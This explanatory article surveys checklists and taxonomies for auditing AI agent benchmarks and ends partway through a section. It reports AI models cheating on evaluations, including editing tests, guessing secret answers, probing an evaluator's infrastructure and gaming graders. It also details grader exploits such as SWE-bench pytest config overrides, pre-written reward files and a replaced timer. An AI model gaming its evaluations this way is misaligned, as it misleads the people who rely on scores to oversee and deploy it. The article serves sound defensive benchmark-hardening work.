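# Checklists and taxonomies for auditing AI agent benchmarks: the flaws they cover and how complete they are

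## The parts of an agent benchmark and the two ways its score can be wrong

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system carries out by acting in a computer environment, and software that automatically scores the results. The agent is usually a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. A task might be to fix a bug in a code library, change a booking in a simulated airline system or break into a deliberately vulnerable server. Companies quote the percentage scores when they release a model, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such benchmarks as a guide to model selection, investment and deployment.

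Some agent benchmark scores are badly wrong. Researchers have found benchmarks that give credit for tasks no agent performed, and others that reject correct work. Since 2025, several groups have collected these faults into checklists and taxonomies. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), and Wang and colleagues followed with a taxonomy of eight flaw classes.

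### The parts of a task

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, has a typical design. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components in each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment), a set of tests, and an "oracle" solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The benchmark also needs tools for the agent and software to run the whole procedure. The table describes these six parts, using an invented task as an example.

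| Part | What it is | In the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text that the agent receives | "The function `median` in `stats.py` gives the wrong number for lists of even length. Fix it." |
| Environment | The files, programs and services around the agent | A container with Python and `stats.py` |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent | A command line and a file editor |
| Reference solution | The answer that the benchmark's authors hold to be correct | A version that sorts the list and, if its length is even, averages the two middle numbers |
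| Grader | The part of the harness that decides whether the agent did the task | Three tests: `[1, 3, 5]` must give 3, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` must give 2.5, `[10, 20]` must give 15 |
| Harness | The software that sets up the task, runs the agent and collects the score | A program that starts the container, passes on the instruction and runs the tests |

"Harness" has a second meaning in the field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, the sense used in the table, from the agent harness or scaffold, which is the software that lets a model call tools. A benchmark score always measures a model and a scaffold together.

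The faulty `median` sorts the list and, when the length is even, returns the element just past the middle, so `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 3. A run begins when the harness starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. The agent opens `stats.py`, tries the function on a few lists, sees the wrong number, edits the code and stops. The harness then copies the tests into the container and runs them. In Harbor, a framework that many developers use to run Terminal-Bench, a test script writes a number to a reward file, and the framework combines those numbers across tasks. Here the reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Because models behave differently between runs, evaluators often repeat each task several times.

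Task authors can check a task in advance by running its reference solution through the same steps. Harbor's "Oracle agent" does this by executing the stored solution in place of a real agent. According to Anthropic, a passing reference solution proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work as configured. The claim about the graders is slightly too strong, because a passing run shows that the tests accept one correct program, but not whether they accept other correct programs or reject wrong ones.

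### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a task that the benchmark scores as done although the agent did not do it, or did it without the ability under test. Suppose the agent adds two lines to `stats.py` that return 2.5 for the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and 15 for `[10, 20]`. All three tests pass, but the code still returns 2 for `[1, 2]`, whose median is 1.5. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, attributes this kind of error to the grader checking only that the unit tests pass, when the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue.

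An agent can also pass with a wrong solution without trying to cheat. All three test lists are already in ascending order, so an agent that averages the middle numbers correctly but deletes the sorting step by mistake will pass, even though its function returns 1 instead of 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`.

A false fail, the opposite error, occurs when the benchmark scores correct work as a failure or when no agent could have done the task. Suppose the author adds a fourth test that requires a particular error message for an empty list, because the reference solution happens to produce that message. The instruction contains nothing about empty lists, so an agent that repairs only the even-length case has done what the author asked but scores 0. Running the reference solution would not reveal the problem, since it passes. Anthropic's rule for authors is that everything the grader checks should be clear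 from the task description.

These examples all concern grading, but either error can also arise before grading starts. Zhu and colleagues call an evaluation rigorous only if it has both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. If the repaired `stats.py` sits in an old backup folder, an agent can copy it without showing any ability to repair programs, and the grader is right to accept it because the function works. If the container ships a `stats.py` that nobody can edit, even the most capable agent fails, and the grader correctly reports the failure.

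A little arithmetic shows how the two errors combine. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent truly completes, *f* the share of correct work that the benchmark rejects, and *p* the share of the remaining tasks that it wrongly accepts. The reported score is

*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*p*.

When *f* and *p* are both 0.1, an agent that truly completes half the tasks scores exactly 50%, even though one verdict in ten is wrong. A plausible score is poor evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. With the same error rates, an agent that completes 10% of the tasks scores 18% and one that completes 90% scores 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64.

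### Why agents are harder to score than multiple-choice answers

In a multiple-choice test, the model returns a letter and the grader compares it with an answer key. The score can be wrong because the key may contain mistakes, a question may be ambiguous, the model may have seen the answers in training, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. But the model cannot open or edit the key, and whether its letter matches the key is unambiguous.

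An agent acts in its environment and changes it. It can read any files its permissions allow, install software and sometimes use the internet. CAISI's *Background* to its study of cheating highlights the ability to execute code, because it opens up many unintended ways of solving a task. Benchmark designers cannot simply remove these abilities, since the tasks depend on them. For example, an internet connection that lets an agent download a package it needs also lets it download a later version of the library that already contains the fix it was asked to write.

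The environment can also fail through no fault of the agent. Kang (2025), one of the creators of ABC, notes in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that such environments need databases, containers and even live websites, each of which can contain bugs. A website that limits the number of requests may block a capable agent halfway through a task. Files left over from one attempt may help or hinder the next.

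The agent's output is also hard to grade because it has no fixed form. A programmer can write a correct `median` function by sorting and averaging, by calling a standard library, or by picking out the middle elements without sorting. Comparing the code's text with a reference solution would reject nearly all correct programs, so benchmark authors test what the program does, but any finite set of tests leaves some inputs unchecked. With written answers, a strict comparison rejects good paraphrases, while a loose one accepts bad answers. The grader also can't rely on the agent's own report. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

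### Reward hacking, cheating and the trust boundary

Reward hacking means raising the score without performing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and may learn an unintended way to get it. Researchers now also use the term for benchmarks, even though the score may not be used as a training reward.

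CAISI prefers the term "evaluation cheating". *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. They divide it into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by copying the repaired file from the backup folder. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring, for example by writing the expected numbers into `stats.py`.

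CAISI's definition depends on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's, so a solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no written rule and didn't understand that the solution was unwelcome. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a different definition. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts actions that are outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, if the model takes them as a shortcut to a goal, and it includes failed attempts. The two institutes' rates are therefore not comparable. Neither definition covers false fails or cases like the agent that carelessly deleted the sorting step.

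The idea of a trust boundary comes from computer security. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program that separates untrusted data from trusted data, which data should cross only after validation. In an agent benchmark, the boundary separates what the agent can change from what the grader relies on. The edited `stats.py` belongs on the agent's side, and the grader should treat it as a file that could contain anything. The tests, the copy of Python that runs them and the reward file belong on the grader's side. If the agent can replace that copy of Python, or write a number to the reward file that remains as the score, the benchmark does not enforce the boundary. Wang and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask of every input to the scoring code, "what if the agent controlled this?"

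### Flaws, exploits and tendencies

A weak trust boundary is a flaw in the benchmark, even if no agent ever notices it. An exploit is a procedure that uses a flaw to raise the score, such as the two lines with the expected numbers. MITRE makes the same distinction in security, defining an attack as an adversary's use of an exploit to take advantage of a weakness. A tendency is a property of a model, namely how often it tries exploits without being asked to.

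Each can occur without the others. Wang and colleagues note that unnecessary internet access may not lead to an immediate exploit if nothing useful is online, though it can become serious when combined with another flaw. Conversely, CAISI found several models editing the test files in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. The edits had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model in CAISI's logs tried at least once to guess the secret answer, but none succeeded.

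This is why two sets of figures for the same benchmark can look contradictory. Wang and colleagues built an exploit that passes nearly all of SWE-bench Verified without solving anything. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's historical logs of the same benchmark and found that agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. Both figures are lower bounds. The exploit shows how much an agent could inflate its score if it tried, while the log search estimates how often a handful of 2025 models did so.

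The low second figure is only weakly reassuring, because models differ in how often they try to cheat. AISI tested five more recent models on its own hacking tasks, and The Decoder reports that the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs). AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter a good deal. Cheating also depends on the task. CAISI recounts that when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. One of AISI's own tasks was accidentally impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. An impossible task, which produces false fails, can therefore also provoke the cheating that produces false passes.

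### Taxonomies, checklists and audits

A flaw taxonomy is a set of named categories for sorting flaws. The `median` tests, for example, might go in a category for tests that accept wrong programs. An audit checklist is a list of questions or rules that a reviewer applies to a benchmark, such as whether the tests cover unusual inputs. In an audit, a reviewer checks the tasks for flaws, for example by submitting a version of `median` without the sorting step, seeing it pass and recording the finding.

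The same group may produce a taxonomy, a checklist and an audit. Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes of flaw from past incidents, turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, and built BenchJack, a tool that audits benchmarks automatically and writes working exploits. Each of the three can still be criticized for different reasons. A taxonomy may lack a category for some kind of flaw. A checklist question may be relevant but too vague for two reviewers to answer the same way. An audit can miss a flaw that both the taxonomy and the checklist cover, because nobody looked at the task that contains it.

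### Decisions that rest on the scores

Organisations use benchmark results to decide which model to buy and how to deploy it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement among the decisions that its draft guidance should inform. False passes distort these choices most when models differ in their tendency to cheat. Suppose two models each truly complete half the tasks on a benchmark without false fails. The first never games the grader and scores 50%. The second games it successfully on two-fifths of the remaining tasks and scores 70%. A buyer who pays for the higher score would mistake this difference in conduct for a difference in skill. CAISI likewise notes that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

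A false fail is at least as worrying for judgements about risk, because a broken test can make a dangerous ability look absent. False passes can leave an evaluator with no usable estimate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length in hours of human work at which the model succeeds half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding those runs removed some of the most informative tasks and left the estimate too uncertain to use. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

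## How the published checklists and taxonomies are organised

Between July 2025 and September 2026, research groups published at least seven schemes for sorting benchmark flaws. ABC sorts them by which condition for a valid measurement fails, and the BenchJack taxonomy by their security cause. Three others, BenchGuard, Auto Benchmark Audit and COBA, start from the parts of a task, such as its instruction or grader. The choice of scheme affects which flaws a reviewer notices first, and sometimes which ones they notice at all. Zhu and colleagues follow BetterBench, a 2024 assessment of AI benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, but they think such earlier work concentrated on tasks without multistep reasoning.

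### Sorting by validity: the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

To build ABC, Zhu and colleagues collected the benchmarks that eight AI providers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had used for models released between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won awards at academic venues, which brought the total to 78. They then kept only those that require multistep reasoning or executing commands, which excluded fact-seeking question sets and short programming exercises. In their appendix, they count 25 benchmarks as agentic at this stage, but the checklist is based on a list of 17.

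The items come from the team's experience of building benchmarks, good practice in existing ones, reports of earlier failures, and advice from neighbouring fields such as software testing. An appendix traces individual items to these sources. For example, the item on isolating the agent from the answers is based on good practice in Cybench and a failure in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The item on measuring test quality with objective metrics, such as the share of code the tests exercise, cites only a 1997 survey of software testing.

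The checklist rests on task validity and outcome validity, the two conditions described earlier. Write *C* for "the agent has the target capability", *S* for "the agent completed the task" and *R* for "the grader reports success". The conditions are then:

- task validity: *C* ⟺ *S*
- outcome validity: *S* ⟺ *R*

In the slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu uses the same double arrow and gives a counter-example to each condition. Each double arrow combines two one-way claims, so the two conditions can fail in four ways. The examples in the table come from benchmarks that the ABC paper discusses, including τ-bench (customer-service tasks) and WebArena (tasks on websites).

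| Failure | Cause | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* without *C* | A shortcut | False pass | An agent that does nothing succeeds at τ-bench requests that the rules forbid |
| *C* without *S* | An impossible or obstructed task | False fail | Limits on requests to WebArena's websites stop a capable agent |
| *R* without *S* | A lenient grader | False pass | A wrong repair passes the unit tests in SWE-bench |
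| *S* without *R* | A strict grader | False fail | The grader cannot read a correct answer because of its format |

If both conditions hold, then *C* ⟺ *R*, and a positive result shows what the benchmark is meant to show. *C* ⟺ *R* can also hold when both conditions are false, because two faults can cancel out. For example, a broken environment might stop every capable agent just before the end, while a lenient grader passes those agents anyway. The results would still track ability, and repairing only the grader would make the benchmark worse. The conditions also simplify by treating capability as all-or-nothing, whereas a real agent may complete the same task in six runs out of ten.

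The task-validity part of ABC has ten items, T.1 to T.10. Three concern tools. The benchmark should specify tool versions (T.1), keep outside services available (T.2), and stop or handle the error if a service fails (T.3). Three concern the environment. The harness should clear leftover data between runs (T.4), isolate the agent from the ground truth (T.5), and use a set-up that does not change over time, which rules out live websites (T.6). The other four concern the implementation. They include verifying the annotated answers (T.7), verifying that each task is solvable (T.8), and supplying an automatic solver that demonstrates this (T.9).

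T.10 has two versions. In the paper's main text, it is a recommendation to inspect outliers in pilot runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. In UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a scoring form with the same ten topics, the last item requires that the implementation contain no vulnerability that would let an agent pass without doing the task. This is much harder to satisfy than inspecting outliers, because a reviewer can hardly ever establish that no vulnerability remains.

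Zhu and colleagues group the 20 items in the outcome-validity part first by the type of result the agent produces and then by the grading method.

| Type of outcome | Grading method | Items | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | String matching | O.a.1–2, O.b.1–3 | An agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer |
| Information acquisition | Judging model | O.c.1–2 | There is evidence that the judge is accurate and agrees with humans |
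| Code generation | Unit tests, fuzz tests (many automatically generated inputs) or end-to-end tests | O.d.1–2, O.e.1–3, O.f.1–2 | Generated inputs affect the program's output |
| State modification | Comparison with a correct final state | O.g.1–3 | The comparison includes things that the agent should have left alone |
| Multistep reasoning | Answer matching or a quality measure | O.h.1–2, O.i.1 | The instruction specifies the answer format |

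This grouping makes the checklist quick to use, since benchmark authors can go straight to the items for their type of grader. But it also means that benchmarks are scored on different items. Zhu and colleagues give one point for each satisfied item and average over the items that apply. Only O.d.1 and O.d.2 apply to a benchmark that relies on unit tests alone, so its outcome score can only be 0, 50 or 100%. WebArena combines string matching, a judging model and state comparison, so ten items apply to it. A higher ABC score for either benchmark would not mean that its grader makes fewer mistakes.

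The third part, on reporting, has 13 items and brings the total to 43. R.1 to R.6 cover openness, protection against models having seen the tasks, and a clear account of what the benchmark measures. R.7 to R.9 cover efforts to reduce flaws and estimate their effect. R.10 to R.13 cover statistical uncertainty, guidance for readers, and comparison with humans and with trivial agents, such as a null agent. A benchmark can satisfy all 13 and still produce wrong verdicts on agents' work. Zhu and colleagues include them because some flaws are unavoidable, for instance when a model does the judging, and readers need to know how far to trust the score.

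The first two parts of ABC overlap in practice, so the part in which an auditor records a flaw is only a rough guide to which equivalence failed. The null agent's success on τ-bench is the paper's main illustration of broken task validity, yet the list of findings places it under O.b.3 and O.g.3, both outcome items. Zhu and colleagues file SWE-Lancer's flaw, that an agent can overwrite the tests with ones that always pass, under T.5, a task item, although a grader that approves unfinished work breaks *S* ⟺ *R*.

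### Sorting by security cause: V1 to V8

The BenchJack taxonomy by Wang and colleagues is narrower, covering flaws that make reward hacking possible. They drew on ABC and reviewed reported cases, including METR's observations of cheating models and the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had copied fixes from the version history in SWE-bench. They analysed the root cause of each case in security terms (isolation, privilege and trust) and checked by hand that the resulting eight classes cover every case they reviewed.

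The Agent-Eval Checklist sorts the 30 questions drawn from these classes into seven groups, which benchmark authors are meant to work through before release. Six of the groups each address one or more of the classes.

| Class | Definition | Checklist group that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or even a process | Isolation (I1–I6) |
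| V2. Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Isolation (I1–I6) |
| V3. Remote code execution into the evaluator | The grader directly parses or runs data that the agent controls | Input handling (H1–H4) |
| V4. LLM-judge prompt injection | Text in the agent's output can steer the judging model | LLM judge robustness (J1–J5) |
| V5. Weak string matching | An answer can pass by containing likely keywords | Scoring robustness (S1–S5) |
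| V6. Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks an easier property than completion of the task | Evaluation logic (L1–L3) |
| V7. Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a signal that the agent can influence | Isolation (I1–I6) |
| V8. Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Sandbox permissions (P1–P5) |

The seventh group, adversarial testing, has two items. A1 is a code review of the scoring functions from an attacker's point of view, and A2 is a trial attack on the whole procedure, from task set-up to scoring. The group has no class of its own; either item could expose a flaw of any class.

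Most of the other items are concrete engineering rules. I1 requires the grading code to be outside the agent's container, H4 requires the grader to check all agent output against an expected format before processing it, and P2 requires the host machine's controls to be out of the agent's reach. L3 is a test in which the benchmark's author runs a null agent on every task and treats any score above zero as a V6 flaw. ABC includes a similar test among its reporting items, but it only requires the author to publish the null agent's score.

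The groups match the classes less closely than they appear to in the table. For example, S3 is in the group for V5, weak string matching, but it has nothing to do with strings. It forbids authors from leaving crashed tasks out of the total without saying so when they compute a percentage.

The classes also overlap, and Wang and colleagues explain how some of them differ. V1 needs a shared environment, while V3 can occur when an agent submits code to a separate test server. V7 extends V3 from code to any signal that the agent might forge. Wang and colleagues rate V8 by what it makes possible in combination with other flaws. One attack can belong to two classes, as their SWE-bench exploit does. The agent adds a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically, and the file changes every test result to a pass. The appendix uses this exploit to illustrate V1, because the file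 runs in the same process as the tests. The list of audited benchmarks gives V7 as SWE-bench Verified's major flaw, because the harness accepts the altered results. Both labels are right, so the classes are better understood as contributing causes than as separate categories, and counts by class need not add up to the number of exploits.

A security taxonomy focuses on the harness, which all the tasks usually share, so it is an efficient way to find faults that affect every task. A reviewer can trace the trust boundary without knowing anything about the tasks' subject matter. The taxonomy is little help in checking whether the reference answer to a particular bioinformatics question is wrong.

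### Sorting by the part at fault

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts flaws into four categories, one for each part of a task, so that someone repairing a benchmark can tell which file to change. The categories are divided into 14 subcategories. The taxonomy belongs to BenchGuard, a tool the team released in April 2026 that uses language models to compare the parts of a task with one another. The team refined the taxonomy while auditing two scientific benchmarks, ScienceAgentBench (data analysis in several sciences) and BIXBench (bioinformatics).

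| Faulty part | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Reference solution (GT) | Wrong logic or method; wrong handling of data; wrong output format |
| Evaluation script (EVAL) | Judge tied to one way of solving the task; check that differs from the instruction; valid output formats not handled; wrong numerical tolerance; random variation ignored |
| Instruction (INST) | Essential information missing; contradiction within the instruction or with another part; task infeasible as written |
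| Environment (ENV) | Missing or conflicting software packages; wrong file paths; unavailable resources, such as network access or enough time |

Tu and colleagues trace many of these defects to "solution fixation". Benchmark authors who already have a solution in mind regard their own choices as obvious and leave them out of the instruction. Someone else who reads only the instruction may not notice that anything is missing. Comparing the instruction with the reference solution reveals the omission, for example a filtering step that only the solution contains.

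Such a comparison reveals a disagreement but not always which side is wrong. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction named one heart-recording file and the reference solution read another, and an editor could fix either. BenchGuard's convention is to assign such ambiguous defects to the instruction, unless the solution is wrong however the instruction is read. A large share of instruction defects in a BenchGuard audit therefore partly reflects this rule.

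Two further rules keep the counts consistent. Under the "one-fix test", findings that a single repair would resolve count as one defect. Under the "split test", a finding counts as two defects if an author could repair one half and leave the other broken. Without these rules, an auditor could double the defect count by describing each defect in two ways.

BenchGuard covers only tasks with a defined input, a target output and a repeatable check. It excludes open-ended conversation, interactive tasks without deterministic verification, and agents whose actions have irreversible real-world effects, such as purchases. Tu and colleagues expect the four categories to hold for any benchmark that executes programs, but think some subcategories may need extending for web navigation or operating-system tasks.

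Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use an even simpler division. Theirs is a separate team from the BenchJack group, and its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, appeared in May 2026. It has three axes:

- Instruction: the text is ambiguous, misleading or lacks critical information, so that a reader cannot tell what a passing answer would be.
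- Environment: the container, tools or files conflict with what the instruction assumes.
- Evaluation: the grader is too narrow, too broad or aimed at something other than the stated objective, or the reference answer is wrong.

The last axis merges two of BenchGuard's categories, the reference solution and the evaluation script. Such broad axes suit the range of the 168 benchmarks the team applied them to. Only 23 of these fall under agents and tool use and 24 under coding; the others include mathematics and medical questions, many of which have little or no environment. The team left out specialised fields such as audio and robotics, tasks with subjective grading, and benchmarks that test evaluation methods themselves. Because the same three axes apply everywhere, a reader can see whether the main problem is vague instructions in one field and poor graders in another. However, the evaluation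 axis gives the same label to graders that reject good answers and graders that accept bad ones, so a count on this axis does not show whether scores are too low or too high.

The severity ratings also differ in what they measure. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues rate a finding 2 if it makes the task unsolvable and 1 if a solver with enough expertise could get around it. Both definitions suit false fails, but it is unclear how to rate a grader that accepts nonsense, since the task remains solvable. BenchGuard's four levels, from critical to low, also mostly describe harm to valid solutions. BenchJack instead bases severity on how easily an agent could exploit the flaw. A "high" finding in one audit may therefore have little in common with a "major" finding in another.

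*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents component-based benchmark auditing (COBA). COBA is based on the view that many errors come from mismatches between four connected parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. The paper organises common problems into a taxonomy of components, and COBA looks for them using fixed rules and reviews by language models.

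An auditor can compare the request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules in pairs, which gives six comparisons. For example, the auditor can check whether the tools can do what the request asks, and whether the scoring rules accept the expected answer. This approach suits benchmarks in which agents act through simulated services, because the tools are a separate component. Suh and colleagues list wrong tool results among the hidden mistakes that benchmarks can contain, alongside unclear instructions, incorrect expected answers and unfair scoring.

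### Sorting by stage, and by the behaviour of tools

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and treats a score as the output of a pipeline with four stages: task construction, observation, scoring and reporting. The schemes above have no separate category for observation, but it is a natural addition for this kind of agent. If a grader judges the work from a screenshot taken before the page has finished loading, the verdict can be wrong even when the task and the scoring rule are sound. Dividing the pipeline by stage also helps a benchmark team see where in its workflow to look for flaws.

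Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examine a single component in more depth, asking whether each simulated tool behaves as described. They define six classes of defect as rules that a program can check. Each rule refers to the state of the environment before and after a call, the call's arguments and the value it returned. A "Phantom Effect", for instance, occurs when a tool signals success but does not make the promised change, as when a booking tool confirms a flight but leaves the database unchanged. The other five are Unenforced Precondition, Ignored Argument, Partial Effect, Invariant Break and Reset Leak. The researchers observed four of the six classes in published benchmarks, but Invariant Break and Reset Leak only in faults they had planted.

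Rules of this kind leave much less room for argument about whether a case fits a class. They still require some judgement, because someone must first translate the tool's description into a precise contract, and simulated tools are simplified on purpose. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless if and only if the interface discloses it to the agent. They also checked the 27 categories of three earlier schemes, including BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit, and found none that covers a success message that does not match the actual change.

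### The main documents compared

| Document | Source material | Sorts by | Size | Direction of error | Benchmarks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, by Zhu and colleagues | 17 benchmarks, reported issues, the team's experience, software-testing practice | Validity condition, then type of outcome and grader | 43 items in 3 parts | Both | Those without multistep reasoning or command execution |
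| V1 to V8 and the Agent-Eval Checklist, by Wang and colleagues | Reported reward hacks and ABC | Security cause | 8 classes; 30 items in 7 groups | False passes | None; recommended for all benchmarks |
| BenchGuard, by Tu and colleagues | Audits of two scientific benchmarks | Faulty part of the task | 4 categories, 14 subcategories | Both, mainly false fails | Open-ended conversation, interactive tasks without deterministic checks, irreversible real-world actions |
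| Auto Benchmark Audit, by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | A common rubric for 168 benchmarks in nine fields | Faulty part of the task | 3 axes | Both, on the same axis | Specialised fields such as audio, subjective grading, tests of evaluation methods |
| COBA, by Suh and colleagues | Common problems in agent benchmarks | Mismatch between parts | 4 components | Either, depending on the mismatch | Its scope is benchmarks for language-model agents |

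The checklists and taxonomies count different things, so the sizes in the table don't measure thoroughness. An ABC item is a requirement that a benchmark meets or fails, a BenchJack class is a kind of cause, and an Auto Benchmark Audit axis is a part of the task. One axis can cover more kinds of flaw than several BenchGuard subcategories combined.

Two faults in the `median` task show how the schemes differ in practice. The first is a test for an empty-list error message that the instruction doesn't mention. An ABC reviewer would find it while verifying the test cases under O.d.1, and would describe it as success without a positive result. A BenchGuard auditor could record it either as missing information in the instruction or as a test that checks something the instruction does not contain. Under Auto Benchmark Audit it would probably count as an instruction problem, since the paper's example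 of that axis is a test with an unstated sorting rule. Under COBA it is a mismatch between the request and the scoring rules, which the auditor can report before deciding which of the two to change. It has no natural place in the BenchJack taxonomy, because no agent gains a point from it.

Now suppose that the tests match the instruction perfectly, but the agent can write a 1 to the reward file and the harness accepts it. A reviewer using the BenchJack taxonomy would look for this flaw under V1 and V7. A reviewer using ABC should find it through the last task-validity item on the scoring form, though that item includes no guidance on where to look. An auditor who only compares the parts of the task with one another has less reason to look for it, because even with this flaw, the instruction, reference solution, tests and environment can all be consistent, and the reference solution will pass.

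## Graders that share a process or an environment with the agent

A reward file that the agent can write to is the simplest case of a wider problem. Every grader has to take some input from the agent's side of the trust boundary, whether a whole container, a log, a score file or a line of text. The BenchJack taxonomy has four classes for the flaws that can result: V1 (isolation failure), V7 (trusting untrusted output), V3 (remote code execution into the evaluator) and V8 (excessive permissions).

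### Grading in the agent's own environment (V1)

Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the container where the agent has been working, usually as root, the administrator account. The tests are added only after the agent stops, but the agent has had access to everything they depend on: the shell, Python, the download tools and any programs still running in the background. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes an attack in which the agent replaces a download utility. When the test setup later calls that utility, it gets a modified test runner that reports success whether or not the agent solved the task.

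These graders run in the whole environment as the agent left it, so they are not isolated from the agent even before the first test runs. A score of 1 means only that a program the agent could have replaced reported a pass.

SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has a more direct version of the fault. Its agents can run Python scripts that read and write any file on the machine, including the password-protected ZIP archive that holds the benchmark's tests. The password stops an agent from reading the tests, but Zhu and colleagues found that the agent can still list the archive's folders and overwrite its contents. It can therefore score 100% without completing any jobs.

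The agent's code can also run in the same process as the grader, as part of a single program with shared memory. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark times them with an ordinary Python function. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) points out that the agent's code can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so the benchmark reports an infinite speed-up. The paper suggests checking the timer for tampering or moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify.

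### SWE-bench Verified, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is a harder case, because its harness already separates the agent from the grader to some extent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 human-validated tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and now labels it "Flawed". The agent receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests, and according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, it passes only if all of them pass after its change. Grading takes six steps:

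1. The agent submits a patch, a text file that lists changes to the code and can also add new files.
2. The harness starts a fresh container with the original code and applies the patch.
3. It restores the test files on the benchmark's list to their official versions.
4. It starts pytest, a widely used testing program for Python. Pytest loads any configuration files it finds, the project's code and the tests.
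5. Pytest runs each test and writes the result to a log.
6. A grading program outside the container searches the log for a line reporting a pass for each required test.

The fault lies in steps 3 to 5. The harness restores only the files on its list, so a new configuration file from the patch stays in place. Pytest loads that file into the Python process that runs the tests and records their results, and such files can change how pytest reports a result. The exploit by Wang and colleagues does this in nine lines. The tests are the official ones, and the program in step 6 reads the log correctly, but the results in the log are false.

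A fresh container and a grading program outside it are sensible precautions, but they fail here because the program's only evidence is a log that the agent's code could alter. Houlamy and colleagues note that the harness's own code contains an acknowledgment that a patch can print passing lines. The harness detects this only when the test command also ends with an error. A score of 100% therefore shows that the logs contained the expected lines for all 500 tasks, but not that any bug was fixed.

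Banning configuration files would not solve the problem either, because Python unit tests normally import the project's code, and the agent has just rewritten part of it. In the `median` task, the tests have to import `stats.py`, so code in that file could change the test results.

### Accepting a result the agent could have written (V7)

FrontierSWE is a set of 17 very long programming tasks from the company Proximal Labs. The agent and the grader take turns in one sandbox, under the same user account. The grader's last step writes a reward file, which Harbor reads as the result. The agent can write to the same folder throughout its run, so it can leave a file with the maximum score there in advance. If the test script crashes before its last step, the agent's file survives and Harbor records full marks for untested work.

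The grader reads only a number from the file, and nothing in the file shows who wrote it. Deleting the file before grading would remove a leftover score, but it would not help if the agent had also replaced the copy of Python that writes the new score. This is why Wang and colleagues list both V1 and V7 for this benchmark.

The signal a grader checks can also be a network request. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack web applications, and one of the goals is to make an application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anyone had contacted that server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed this check, and found that the agents could reach the server directly from the same container network, without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% once the server refused these direct requests.

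Every grader needs the agent's output, but V7 is most dangerous when the grader accepts a verdict rather than a value. If `median` returns 2.5, the grader can compare that number with an answer it holds itself, but if the agent's container returns "passed", the grader has nothing to compare it with.

### Executing text from the agent (V3)

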